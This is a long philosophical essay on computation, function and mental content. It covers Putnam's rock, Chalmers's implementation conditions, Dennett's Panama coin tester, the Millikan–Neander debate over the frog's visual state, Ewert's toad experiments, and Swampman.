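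One objection to the proof is that "s1 or s4" is not a genuine state of a rock. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, did not rely on this objection because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Dennett's test for real patterns might supply one, since listing which minutes count as green takes as long as recording the sequence itself. But Chalmers found a more direct fault in the proof.

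### What the rock would have done

According to Chalmers, a system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions under different conditions. Suppose a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01. The rock might then have entered a state outside all six collections, and Putnam's construction assigns no colour to such a state. Putnam's argument about causes does not help, because it takes the outside influences during the next minute as given, and the present state has to lead to the next one without that information.

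Transitions that don't occur during a run also matter. Suppose the lights have a fourth state, flashing amber, which leads to red. If the lights never flash during the six minutes, no state of the rock corresponds to flashing, so nothing about the rock makes it true that flashing would lead to red. Putnam's rock matches only a *trace*, the record of a single run, but an automaton also includes the transitions that the run didn't use.

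This requirement excludes less than it seems to. Chalmers himself proved that any object containing a clock and a dial can meet it. In a diver's watch, the hands serve as the clock because they keep moving whatever happens around them, and the rotating ring serves as the dial because it stays where the diver puts it. With the ring in one position, successive minutes can stand for green, amber, red and green again. With the ring in a second position, they can stand for flashing amber, red, green and so on. Every state of the lights then has a counterpart in the watch, and each leads to the correct successor as long as no reading of the hands recurs. Chalmers thought that most physical objects probably contain something like a clock and a dial. He attributed the problem to the automata, which have no inputs and so can only follow a fixed sequence of states. Even a correct description of a system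 as one of them therefore tells us very little.

Requiring a system to respond correctly to inputs rules out far more. Real traffic lights may respond to a pedestrian's button, so the state after green depends on whether someone has pressed it. The watch's hands move the same way whatever anyone presses. WordStar has to respond to every key in every situation, and a wall has no states that change in the right way when someone types. Putnam accepted that we cannot assign inputs and outputs as freely as inner states. He fell back on the claim that anything with the right outputs for its inputs implements the automaton, however it works inside.

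Chalmers showed that this fallback is close to the truth. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another, the prime-tester, checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a complete record of its past inputs, we can let each possible record stand for the state the prime-tester would have reached after those inputs. The first machine then implements the prime-tester. A similar construction may work for Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply in a table.

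### Parts that vary separately

To exclude such cases, Chalmers required the machine's inner structure to match that of the computation. A real computer's memory has many cells, each with its own state, and what happens in one cell depends on what is in certain others. Chalmers therefore described a computation as a set of components, each with its own value and rule for changing. A physical system implements the computation only if a separate region corresponds to each component and the regions affect one another as the rules require.

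A record of past inputs is no longer enough. A region that stores only its own history cannot respond correctly when another region holds a different value. Each region would have to store the contents of all the others at every step, so a system of three regions would triple in size each time. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. Such a system is logically possible, and Chalmers left open the question of why it does not really count as an implementation. His condition may also be too strict, since ordinary computers sometimes move a value from one part of memory to another. But among objects that could actually exist, only those with the right causal structure meet the condition, and Searle's wall almost certainly does not.

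In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the trace of a given automaton. This matters for consciousness, where the philosopher Tim Maudlin had asked, as Chalmers acknowledges, whether blocking a currently idle connection could really change what someone is experiencing. It matters much less for what a system can do, which depends on how it would behave in other circumstances. We say a stopped clock doesn't tell the time because its hands would show the same thing at any other hour. Similarly, a device that happens to produce a perfect letter but would ignore the delete key is not a working word processor.

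Gualtiero Piccinini gives a different reason why walls don't compute. On his account, as Ma and Kanai (2026) present it in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, computation requires a mechanism with functional parts that handle digits or similar items according to rules that depend on differences between the items, not on their material. Calling one kind of digit "0" and another "1" is arbitrary, but sorting voltages into kinds is not, because the mechanism itself treats all voltages of one kind alike. A wall has no parts with the job of processing digits, so it computes nothing. This removes the triviality completely as long as having a job does not depend on an observer, though Searle thought that it does.

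### One circuit, AND and OR

Bishop and Nasuto use an example, which they credit to Spencer and colleagues, to show that even when all these requirements are met, what a circuit computes depends on how someone labels the voltages. The example is a small electronic circuit with two inputs and one output. It outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
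|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

With the first labelling, the output is true only if both inputs are true, so the circuit computes AND. With the second, the output is true if at least one input is true, so it computes OR. Both labellings meet Chalmers's conditions. The circuit would respond correctly to every input under either, and no fact about its parts favours one labelling over the other.

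The circuit's surroundings need not settle which gate it is. Suppose it controls a metal press that should run only while the operator has a hand on each of two buttons. A button sends 5 volts while someone holds it down, and an output of 5 volts runs the press. One engineer calls the circuit an AND gate, because the press runs if the left *and* the right buttons are down. Another calls it an OR gate, because the press stops if the left *or* the right hand is off. The wiring determines what each voltage does to the press, but both engineers are right. They would also agree about every fault. If the press ran with one hand free, the circuit would have failed both as an AND gate and as an OR gate.

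Choosing between AND and OR is rather like choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The traveller's watch differs in this respect, because it is right or wrong depending on which city's time she wants. Some circuits even compute the same function under either labelling. A full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry digit, is still an adder if we swap "true" and "false" throughout. Bishop and Nasuto accept that more complex circuits have fewer consistent readings, but they insist that some choice of labels always remains.

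Preston thinks that a computer's designers have already assigned 0 and 1 to particular voltages before anyone buys it, and that a user can be mistaken about this historical fact. He compares the assignment to currency. Whether a piece of paper is money depends on what a central bank once did, not on what the person holding it thinks, and two countries could give the same design of note different values. Preston therefore prefers "assignment-dependent" to "observer-relative". His view fits the way people talk about laptops, but it bases the attribution on how the machine was built rather than on how anyone interprets it now. It also makes the assignment look more important than it is, since he agrees that it doesn't matter which label goes with which voltage.

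### The chess program and the lamps

Use matters more in another of Bishop and Nasuto's examples, in which a program plays chess against a human opponent. An artist then connects the same program to a strip of coloured lamps. Each square of the board controls one lamp, and the piece on that square sets the lamp's colour. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it.

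That goes too far, because the program makes the same transitions in both settings and would respond in the same way to the same inputs. But its states are about different things in each setting, so different things count as errors. If a bug moves a bishop like a rook, the opponent can object to the move, but the artist may prefer the new colours.

Frances Egan's account of mental content makes a similar division. A theory of vision can specify the mathematical function that part of the visual system computes. Researchers also say that this part's states represent edges in the scene, to explain how computing the function helps an animal to see. Egan holds that what a state is about therefore depends partly on what researchers want to explain, in a way that the mathematical description does not.

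Joshua Bongard, a roboticist, and Michael Levin, a biologist, extend the point from content to computation, claiming that a single biological or engineered system can compute different things for different observers at the same time. In principle, one person could get the answer to one problem by measuring a plate's slow vibrations, while another gets the answer to a different problem by measuring its fast ones. Chalmers would accept such cases. He noted that one computer can run several programs at once, and that most physical systems implement more than one automaton, if only trivial ones. But each observer of the plate finds vibrations that were there before she measured them, so her interests select one of several computations rather than create it. We can't get answers from Putnam's rock this way, because we have to know the sequence of colours before we can assign them to its states.

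### What an experiment can correct

The dispute revived in 2026, mainly because of claims about consciousness in AI systems. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent description". He argues that physical processes are continuous, and that only an agent that already has experiences can divide them into a finite set of meaningful states. His example is a changing voltage that one person could read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and another as stock-market prices.

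Ma and Kanai reply that Lerchner conflates different kinds of choice. Renaming a circuit's voltages changes no prediction, so experiments cannot show that a name is wrong. But a researcher also has to decide where the system ends, which variables to track and which of them to disturb, and these decisions can be wrong. If she models the circuit in the press as though its output depended only on the left button, she can discover the mistake by holding that button down and releasing the right one. Ma and Kanai argue that once she has fixed the boundary, the variables and the possible disturbances, the system's responses determine how finely she should divide its states. They require a structure that renaming leaves unchanged and that interventions can reveal. Lerchner's voltage record is a single run, so it lacks such a structure for much the same reason as Putnam's rock.

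Ma and Kanai's standard is demanding in another way. The bimetallic strip that serves as the sensor in an old thermostat bends with temperature whatever anyone calls it, and it responds lawfully when someone heats it. But they treat the strip as having only one variable, so it lacks parts that constrain one another and fails their test for the kind of computation that might matter to consciousness. A lookup table such as Block's also fails.

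Bishop and Nasuto are unconvinced by defences of this type because they think a mechanism limits the computational descriptions that fit it but never narrows them to one. They make the same reply to Marcin Miłkowski, who appeals to natural selection. They say selection favours mechanisms that help an organism survive but does not give those mechanisms a unique computation, because the same evolved mechanism would fit incompatible descriptions. Their evidence, the AND/OR circuit, is too weak to support this conclusion. "Runs if both hands are on" and "stops if either hand is off" state the same fact, and an animal with such a circuit would behave identically whichever description a biologist preferred.

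They have a stronger case about boundaries and levels of detail. Ma and Kanai concede that researchers have to choose a boundary, and that different measures can favour different levels of detail in the same system. An experiment can rule out bad choices and still leave several good ones. Someone who asks what *the* computation in a brain is may therefore get several correct answers, and which one she wants will depend on her interests. This is a much weaker claim than Searle's, since none of those answers would be correct for a wall.

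### A word processor in an empty office

Suppose everyone has left for good and one computer is still running WordStar. For Searle, there is no computation left in the machine itself, only an electronic circuit changing state, though he counted the designers among his "observers". Preston would say it is still computing, because its designers' assignment still holds. Chalmers would agree, but without appealing to the designers, because a book that fell on a key would still make the corresponding shape appear on the screen. That shape is a letter, though, only because people write with it. So without interpreters the machine keeps its computational organisation, but the meaning of the text still derives from the people who used to read it.

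Observers with different interests can agree about that organisation if they test the same parts at the same level of detail. Engineers who label the voltages differently will still find the same faults. Chess players and artists may find different faults, because they disagree about what the states are for.

If lightning fused some scrap into an exact duplicate of the computer, Chalmers would have to say that it runs WordStar too, because his conditions concern only present causal structure. For Preston, it would compute nothing until somebody adopted it and assigned its states. Piccinini's answer depends on what gives a mechanism its function. If function comes from design or natural selection, the duplicate has none and so does not compute, even though it works just as the original does.

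## The vending machine moved to Panama and the frog that snaps at pellets

Design and natural selection can both give a part its function, but philosophers disagree about whether they do so in the same sense. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) approached the question through a drinks machine in the United States. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine's coin tester goes into a state Dennett called Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put the tester into Q, and now and then it rejects a good quarter. Both count as mistakes because the machine's makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

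Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 have a different design from the US quarter, but American mints struck them from the same stock. The two coins have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material, so a standard coin tester cannot distinguish them. In the US, a quarter-balboa that gets someone a drink is a slug, or fake coin, while for a drinks seller in Panama the slug is the US quarter. The move changes which coins the machine accepts by mistake, even though the machine works exactly as before.

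### The first coin in Panama

Suppose the machine was used in the US for ten years before the move, and a customer in Panama now puts in the first quarter-balboa. The machine goes into its usual state, which could be either another mistake about quarters or a correct detection of the local coin. Dennett, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, held that the answer depends on how the machine got there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first response is a correct detection, since detecting those coins is now the machine's function. If someone shipped it by mistake, its first response in Panama means nothing. Its responses start to mean something when somebody notices that the machine is useful there and puts it to work, which could happen straight away.

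Nothing inside the device has to change. Dennett imagined fitting it with a counter that reads 1,435,792 when it leaves the US. He thought the first quarter-balboa would be a correct detection even if the new owner forgot to reset the counter. He is less convincing about the accidental shipment, because the designers meant the device to detect US quarters and nobody has yet given it another job. We could equally call the first quarter-balboa a false detection, though few people would think it matters much which we say about a coin tester.

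### Original and derived intentionality

When Dennett first proposed a coin tester as a simple example of misrepresentation, Jerry Fodor told him it was irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Fodor thought people's mental states have *original intentionality*, meaning that they are about things independently of anyone else's purposes. Dennett counted Searle, Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke on Fodor's side, and himself and Millikan on the other.

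To show where he and his opponents disagreed, Dennett imagined a planet with animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. Someone takes a man called Jones there, and Jones sees one of them through a window. Dennett's opponents hold that he is either mistaking the animal for a horse or having a true thought about the local species, and that there is a fact about which, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact to decide between the two, just as with the coin tester and the rival interpretations of Ella.

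In his main argument, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She will sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401, and she builds a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and decide whether to cooperate with other robots. She cannot foresee everything it will meet, so she designs it to make its own plans. Some of them may turn out badly for her, for instance if another robot persuades it to serve a different cause. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot only seems to plan and decide. But Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes, and Dennett concluded that our own intentionality is derived in the same way as the robot's.

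Unlike the robot's owner, who has purposes before she builds anything, genes have no purposes and natural selection has no foresight. Dennett considered this a merit of his view, because the chain of borrowed purposes can end in a process that represents nothing. He later compared this, in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, with Alan Turing's idea that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

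A defender of original intentionality can accept all of this biology. If natural selection has no purposes, then thoughts that get their content from natural selection do not get it from anyone's purposes, so they are still original in the defender's sense. A shopping list, by contrast, gets its content from the shopper. Part of the dispute, then, is whether "derived" should cover both what a list gets from its writer and what a brain gets from its evolutionary history.

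Kripke treated people differently from machines because people seem to know their own meanings directly. Whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, but Kripke sympathised with the reply that it would be bizarre if a person had only indirect access to what she means by "plus". Dennett denied that people have this special authority. The moved coin tester acquires a new meaning without any internal change, and he thought the same could in principle happen to us.

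Dretske wanted meaning to make a difference to the system that has it. He told Dennett that the survival robot could gain original intentionality, but only after it had learned from its own surroundings. Fodor objected that no sharp line separates the period in which a state acquires its meaning from the later period in which it can be wrong. Dennett added that if trial and error within one lifetime can establish a meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to as well.

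Dennett also concluded that no fact determines what a part is for when more than one interpretation has good support. This does not follow from the claim that natural selection designed us. A process without intentions can still have definite causes and effects, and it may be a historical fact that an organ spread because of one of its effects rather than another.

### Functions from past effects

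The philosopher Larry Wright suggested in the 1970s that to give a thing's function is to say why it is there. On this view, a part's *etiological function* is whichever of its past effects explains why it, or its kind, exists. There are still hearts because their pumping kept our ancestors alive, not because of their thumping noise.

Karen Neander gave a more exact definition in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. For a part of an organism to have a certain function, two things must be true:

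- Parts of the same type did this thing in the organism's ancestors, and it contributed to their *inclusive fitness*, which is their success in passing on genes, directly or through relatives.
- This contribution caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce the part.

Under this definition, a part can have a function that it fails to perform. The pineal gland in the brain has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin. If an injury leaves someone's gland unable to secrete any, the gland still has that function, because its ancestry has not changed. If a part's function were whatever it can do now, the damaged gland would have lost that function and so could not be failing at it. Searle would reply that calling this a failure adds our own preference for survival. But supporters of the definition use "malfunction" to mean only that a part does not do what made natural selection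 favour parts of its type, whether or not that is bad.

Several philosophers have used such functions to explain how a state can be false. A state that is about whatever causes it can never be wrong, as the example of the faulty doorbell showed. The etiological account avoids this problem by holding that some of a state's causes, or some of the conditions that accompany it, have a special role in its history.

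In Millikan's example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive. When there was danger, diving sometimes saved them, and those successes explain why beavers still react this way. A slap therefore signals danger even if many slaps are false alarms, and an alarm can be false without anyone watching the beavers.

### What the frog's state is about

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and will swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog makes a mistake when it does this. They agree that a signal in its visual system triggers the tongue and that natural selection shaped both, but disagree about which part of that history determines what the signal represents.

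Millikan starts with the system that uses the state. The tongue mechanism spread because it fed frogs, and it could do so only when there was food in front of them. The state is therefore about frog food, and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. Neander starts with what triggers the state. A frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. It responds to size, darkness and movement, so the state is about something small, dark and moving. The pellet has all three features, so the state is accurate even though the pellet isn't food.

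Others have proposed contents that combine or replace these. Nicholas Agar chose small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez argued for the natural kind that explains why the useful features usually occur together, which in the standard example is the fly. The proposals give different verdicts on the same events:

| The state is about | A moving pellet | An edible, dark, moving beetle | The experimenter's hand |
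|---|---|---|---|
| frog food | false | true | false |
| a small, dark, moving thing | true | true | false |
| small, dark, moving food | false | true | false |
| a fly | false | false | false |

The last column is there because critics doubted that Neander's account allowed for error. Frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own legs. Neander can call the states that trigger these attempts false, because their function is to respond to small things and hands are not small.

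Neander's theory has difficulty ruling out causes nearer to the frog than the fly is. Light from the fly and the pattern on the retina also trigger the frog's state, so the state might be about either of them. Neander replied that responding to the light was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Natural selection favoured the response to light only because it helped frogs respond to objects.

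Millikan's theory has the opposite problem, because a frog needs more than food to feed successfully. An infected fly can kill it, and so can a nearby crow. Her theory therefore seems to imply that the frog's state is about uninfected food with no crow nearby. She answered that the visual system can't have the function of producing states that match this condition unless it has some sign that food is uninfected, and it has none. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on what the visual system can detect, which brings her closer to Neander.

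Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimu make the difference between the theories clearer. A mutation gave these colour-blind animals an enjoyable state that red things trigger. Every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it protected them in this way. According to Millikan's theory, the state is about the absence of snorf, though a living kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepted this result. According to Neander's theory, the state is about red, which explains much better why a kimu would run to the flag.

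### Toads and moving stripes

Neander argued that the right content is the one scientists need to explain how the animal sees. The most detailed evidence comes from toads. In the 1960s, the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began to study how they catch prey. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, compared the behaviour of 20 common toads with the activity of 89 nerve cells.

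The toads saw black shapes moving horizontally across a white background, 7 cm from their eyes. The shapes were a square with 2.5 mm sides and stripes made by stretching it to two, four, eight or ten times its length in one direction. A stripe that moved lengthwise was called a "worm", and one that moved with its long edge leading was called an "antiworm". The experimenters measured how often each toad turned towards the shape, which is the first step in catching prey. Toads preferred worms, and the longer an antiworm was, the less often they turned towards it.

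To find cells whose activity matched the toads' behaviour, the researchers showed the same kinds of shape to paralysed animals and recorded from the retina and two brain regions that receive signals from it, the thalamus and the optic tectum. They then calculated the correlation between each class of cell's activity and the toads' turning as the shapes grew longer. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

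| Class of cell | Cells recorded | Correlation for worms | Correlation for antiworms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, R2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Retina, R3 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Retina, R4 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Thalamus, TH3 | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Tectum, T5(1) | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tectum, T5(2) | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the T5(2) cells matched the toads' behaviour equally well for both kinds of stripe. The correlations use only five lengths of each kind, so the gap between T5(2) and R2 would not mean much by itself. Later experiments made the case stronger. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert describes recordings from freely moving toads. A T5(2) cell fired strongly just before the toad turned towards a worm, but gave only one or two impulses for an antiworm. After damage to part of the thalamus, neither the cell nor the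 toad distinguished worms from antiworms. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells made toads try to catch prey that was not there.

Two further results support Neander's view. In freely moving toads, cells in the tectum responded to an object's real size, whereas retinal cells responded to how large it looked from where the toad sat. This suggests that the tectal state concerns the object and not its image on the retina. When Ewert and his colleagues used white stripes on a black background, toads snapped at the rear end and usually missed. Ewert attributes this to the cells' reaction to a change from light to dark, which occurs at the front edge of a black stripe but the rear edge of a white one. To predict this mistake, we have to know what triggers the cells, and knowing that toads need food doesn't help.

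These experiments do not refute Millikan, however. None of the stripes was edible, so on her view the toads were wrong every time they turned towards one, and the experiments show how to fool them. Ewert calls the T5(2) cells *prey* detectors. He rejects "worm detector" because the cells also respond to other shapes, and because beetles, woodlice and millipedes also move along their long axis. But he defines prey by which shapes toads try to catch, so his label does not support her view either.

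The experiments also measured what the cells do now, not why natural selection favoured them. Newly metamorphosed toads that have never caught anything already prefer worms to antiworms, which is good evidence that the preference is inherited. But to conclude that the cells' function is to respond to such shapes, we also need the premise that the response helped toads' ancestors to feed.

### New jobs for old parts

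A coin tester has no genes, so Neander's definition does not apply to it directly. Philosophers who favour etiological functions have several ways to extend the idea to artefacts.

The simplest answer is to appeal to the designer. The first coin tester of a new type had the function of detecting quarters before it had detected any, because an engineer built it to do so. Millikan includes such cases by letting new things take their functions from whatever produces them. If an engineer's intentions have the function of bringing about what she intends, the prototype inherits a function from them.

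Copying can also give artefacts functions that nobody planned. Suppose a manufacturer adds a rubber flap to the coin slot to stop it rattling. The flap doesn't reduce the noise, but it keeps out rain, so machines with the flap break down less and owners reorder them. After enough orders, the flap is still there because it keeps out rain, even if nobody has noticed this effect. Millikan allows for functions of this kind, which arise when people reproduce something because of its past success.

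A third source of functions is learning. Dretske and David Papineau both held that it can establish them within one animal's life. A rat keeps a response because it brought food, much as a species keeps a trait because it helped earlier members survive and reproduce. Learning might also give functions to a coin tester that adjusted its own settings after each error, and perhaps to a trained language model.

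Functions can also change. Penguins' ancestors flew with their forelimbs, but penguins' flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that a part's function depends on *recent* selection, or whatever has lately kept the part from disappearing. The giant panda's "thumb" is an enlarged wrist bone that now does a thumb's work. Dennett said that it was no more really a wrist bone than it is a thumb. On the recent-selection view, the bone's function has changed. There may be no exact generation when this happened, but that is no reason to doubt what the bone did long ago or does now.

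The move to Panama is a quick version of the same change, because the franchise holder can give the coin tester a new function in one decision, whereas natural selection needs many generations. But moving an animal does not always change the content of its states. Suppose frogs reach an island that has no flies but plenty of edible beetles. If their state was about flies, its content may slowly change as the beetles keep the population alive. If it was about food, or about small, dark, moving things, its content stays the same.

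Dennett also considered someone who sets out to make a pocket watch but produces something that keeps terrible time and is a superb paperweight. He thought that neither the maker's intention nor any later owner's choice could settle what such a thing is for. But we can give more than one answer. It is a bad watch because its maker built it to tell the time, and if people keep it on their desks for years because it holds down paper, it is also a good paperweight.

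### Whether the frog needs an interpreter after all

Fodor thought that etiological functions could not settle what the frog's state is about. He imagined a pond where the flies, and only the flies, are small, dark and moving. In that pond, snapping at flies is exactly as useful to frogs as snapping at small, dark, moving things. If we can describe the function either way, and the content depends on which description we choose, then the content is observer-relative.

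The answer to this version is that natural selection depends on causes, and two features that always occur together can still have different effects. A frog in Fodor's pond would snap at a pellet if there were one, and would ignore a large, pale fly. So its eye responds to size and colour, not to species. Likewise, flies fed the frogs because they were nutritious, not because they were dark.

A harder version of the problem arises when a trait has a chain of effects. Neander's example is an antelope population in which a change in haemoglobin improved oxygen uptake. This let the antelopes climb higher to richer pasture, where they became healthier and left more offspring. Natural selection favoured the change because of all these effects, so any of them could count as its function. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to dark, moving things, which helped the frog to catch them, which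 fed it. Neander takes the detector's content from the beginning of this chain, and Millikan takes it from further along.

Their reasons for choosing differently involve what people want to explain. Neander appeals to the needs of vision science. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's choice for the kimu because she thinks talk about content should make an animal's behaviour look reasonable, and avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. So the objection is partly right, because an observer's interests help decide which link in the chain is called "content", but they don't create the links. Each link is a historical fact and can fail in its own way. When the frog snapped at the pellet, the detector did what it evolved to do, but the tongue mechanism did not get the frog fed, and there is no third fact about whether the frog was *really* wrong.

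Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that the view that content depends on our purposes is a stable position. She thinks that defending it leads to one of its rivals, which are dualism, the denial that content exists, and the naturalism she defends. Naturalism is enough for the frog, since both candidate contents come from natural facts. Whether it is enough for people is less clear. Someone who believes there is a fly in her soup does not believe there is food in it, and a theory of human thought has to keep those beliefs apart. Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that no existing informational or teleological theory distinguishes contents that finely. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and still describes it as one of the main reasons people expect the naturalist project to fail.

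### With nobody at the coin slot

On the etiological account, the drinks machine would keep its function if everyone left Panama, like the watch in the empty house, though it could never have acquired it without people. The frog's ancestors, by contrast, ate flies and left offspring long before anyone described them, so the frog can fail to catch food, or snap at something much too large, even if no interpreter has ever existed.

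People with different interests will agree about which discs the coin tester accepts, but not always about which acceptances are mistakes. A collector in Panama who used the machine to find US quarters would count every quarter-balboa as a false alarm, while the franchise holder would count it as a sale. Both are right about their own use of the machine, and the etiological account can add only that one of those uses explains why the machine is there. Similarly, an ecologist interested in what the frog eats and a physiologist interested in what its eye responds to may give the same state different contents. But their interests don't affect whether the pellet is nutritious, and they can agree about everything that went wrong when the frog swallowed it.

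## Swampman, the duplicate with no past

On the etiological account, a frog's ancestry determines what counts as a mistake when it snaps at something. An exact copy of the frog with no ancestors therefore couldn't make mistakes, however closely it behaved like the original. Philosophers usually discuss this problem with a copy of a man. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the two apart.

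### Two reasons to deny him thoughts

Davidson nevertheless thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He can't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he didn't learn the word in a setting that would give it that meaning. Davidson did not see how Swampman could mean anything by his words or have any thoughts.

But Davidson did not think this had to last. In a footnote, he said he was not denying that something created by accident or by engineers could think. Swampman only needs time to build up a history of contact with the things he seems to talk about.

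In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan recalls a similar case she published in 1984, in which random molecules come together to form your exact double. She also denied that the double would have beliefs, hopes or fears, but her reason was that it would have no evolutionary history. A year with Davidson's wife would give Swampman the personal history that Davidson asked for, but not the ancestry that Millikan also requires.

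Her conclusion follows from the etiological account in a few steps:

1. A heart has the function of pumping blood only if earlier hearts of the same type pumped blood, and natural selection favoured them because they did.
2. Swampman's heart does not descend from any earlier heart. It matches Davidson's by coincidence, and what explains its existence is the lightning, not anything that hearts did in the past.
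3. His heart therefore pumps blood without having the function of pumping blood.
4. A brain state gets its content from the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. Swampman's brain came from the same lightning, so its mechanisms have no functions either.
5. His brain states are therefore not about anything, and none of them is true or false.

Millikan accepts that if one of Swampman's heart valves sticks, the valve has not failed at anything, and that if he sits down where there is no chair, he has not made a mistake. She says that his organs work properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests, and that if his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking. In Swampman's case, then, she agrees with what Searle says about everyone's heart.

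### Why the theory's defenders are not worried

Neander replied that biologists define a species by descent, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*, and that philosophers have no right to change the definition. Millikan agreed about the biology, but thought someone still had to show that the dispute was about more than words. She compared it to a dispute William James described, over whether a man goes round a squirrel when he walks round a tree and the squirrel, clinging to the trunk, keeps its belly towards him. The answer depends only on what we mean by "round".

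She answered that humans form a *real kind*, a group whose members resemble each other for a reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. Humans are alike because they inherit copies of genes from a common stock, and because natural selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Neither process made Swampman like us. We know that humans salivate, so we can infer that Davidson does, and therefore that his replica does. But the last step works only because we know from the story that Swampman is a replica. Without that information, we couldn't use what we know about humans to infer anything about what might come out of a swamp.

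This is a good argument about which creatures a science of human beings covers, but it is less convincing about functions. A cardiologist who learned that her new patient was Swampman would still know which arteries to examine and what would happen to him if one of them closed. Her predictions would be the same even if she had to stop calling the closed artery a fault.

Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. People identified water as a clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid before chemists found out what it consists of. We can imagine another liquid with the same everyday properties, but that is no objection to the chemists' discovery. Likewise, people identify beliefs and desires by the part they play in producing behaviour. Papineau claims that, in the actual world, the states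 that play this part are ones with a history of selection. If the world contained plenty of Swamppeople, the claim would be false, but an imaginary Swampman is no evidence against it.

Papineau had earlier held that a good theory could override our intuition that Swampman has beliefs. He changed his mind when a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Most people who eat meat think killing a person is worse than killing a cow because people have plans and relationships, which require beliefs and desires. Papineau thought it would clearly be wrong to eat Swampman. He therefore argued in 2001 that we care about what beliefs and desires do, whatever their history, and that his theory even allows us to say Swampman has them.

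That made the theory easier to defend, but also weaker. It now implied only that no actual belief lacked a history, not that a state without one couldn't be a belief. The comparison with water also fails in an important way, as Papineau admits. A liquid's molecular structure helps to cause its behaviour, whereas we learn nothing about how a heart pumps by classifying it as a heart from its ancestry. He replies that history is still informative when we only partly understand how something works. If someone is using an old bicycle as a spinning wheel, knowing that it was once a bicycle explains its quirks. That is true, but it only makes history evidence about what a part does, and doesn't show that history gives the part its function.

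Papineau now again denies that Swampman would have beliefs. Systems that represent the world evolved separately in many animals, yet they share a range of features. He argues that similar selection pressures explain the resemblance, and that a history of selection is therefore part of what representation is. The explanation is plausible, but Swampman's brain would have the same features without that history, and they would guide his behaviour just as well.

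### Accidents that happen and copies that engineers could make

Swampman may be impossible, not just improbable. Millikan reports biologists' objection that large molecules such as haemoglobin form only through long chains of reactions in the right order, not whenever the right ingredients collide. The laws of physics do seem to allow a decomposed body to reassemble itself by running every process in reverse, but Millikan suspects that the resulting man's own processes, such as digestion, would run backwards too.

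Smaller accidents happen all the time. A mutation may give a bacterium a new enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic, so the bacterium survives while its neighbours die. By Neander's definition, the enzyme has no function in that first bacterium, because natural selection hasn't yet favoured anything for having it. A defender of the definition can reasonably call the first success luck and say that the function came later, but can't dismiss the case as imaginary.

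Engineers' copies are easier for the etiological account to explain than Swampman, because they have a past. Papineau discusses an example by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson in which surgeons replace a damaged part of a patient's brain with a silicon implant that restores her lost beliefs. Natural selection never favoured such implants, but a technician designed this one to do the job, so it can inherit its function from the technician's intentions, as a new type of coin tester does from its engineer's. The same reasoning applies to a heart that engineers print from a scan.

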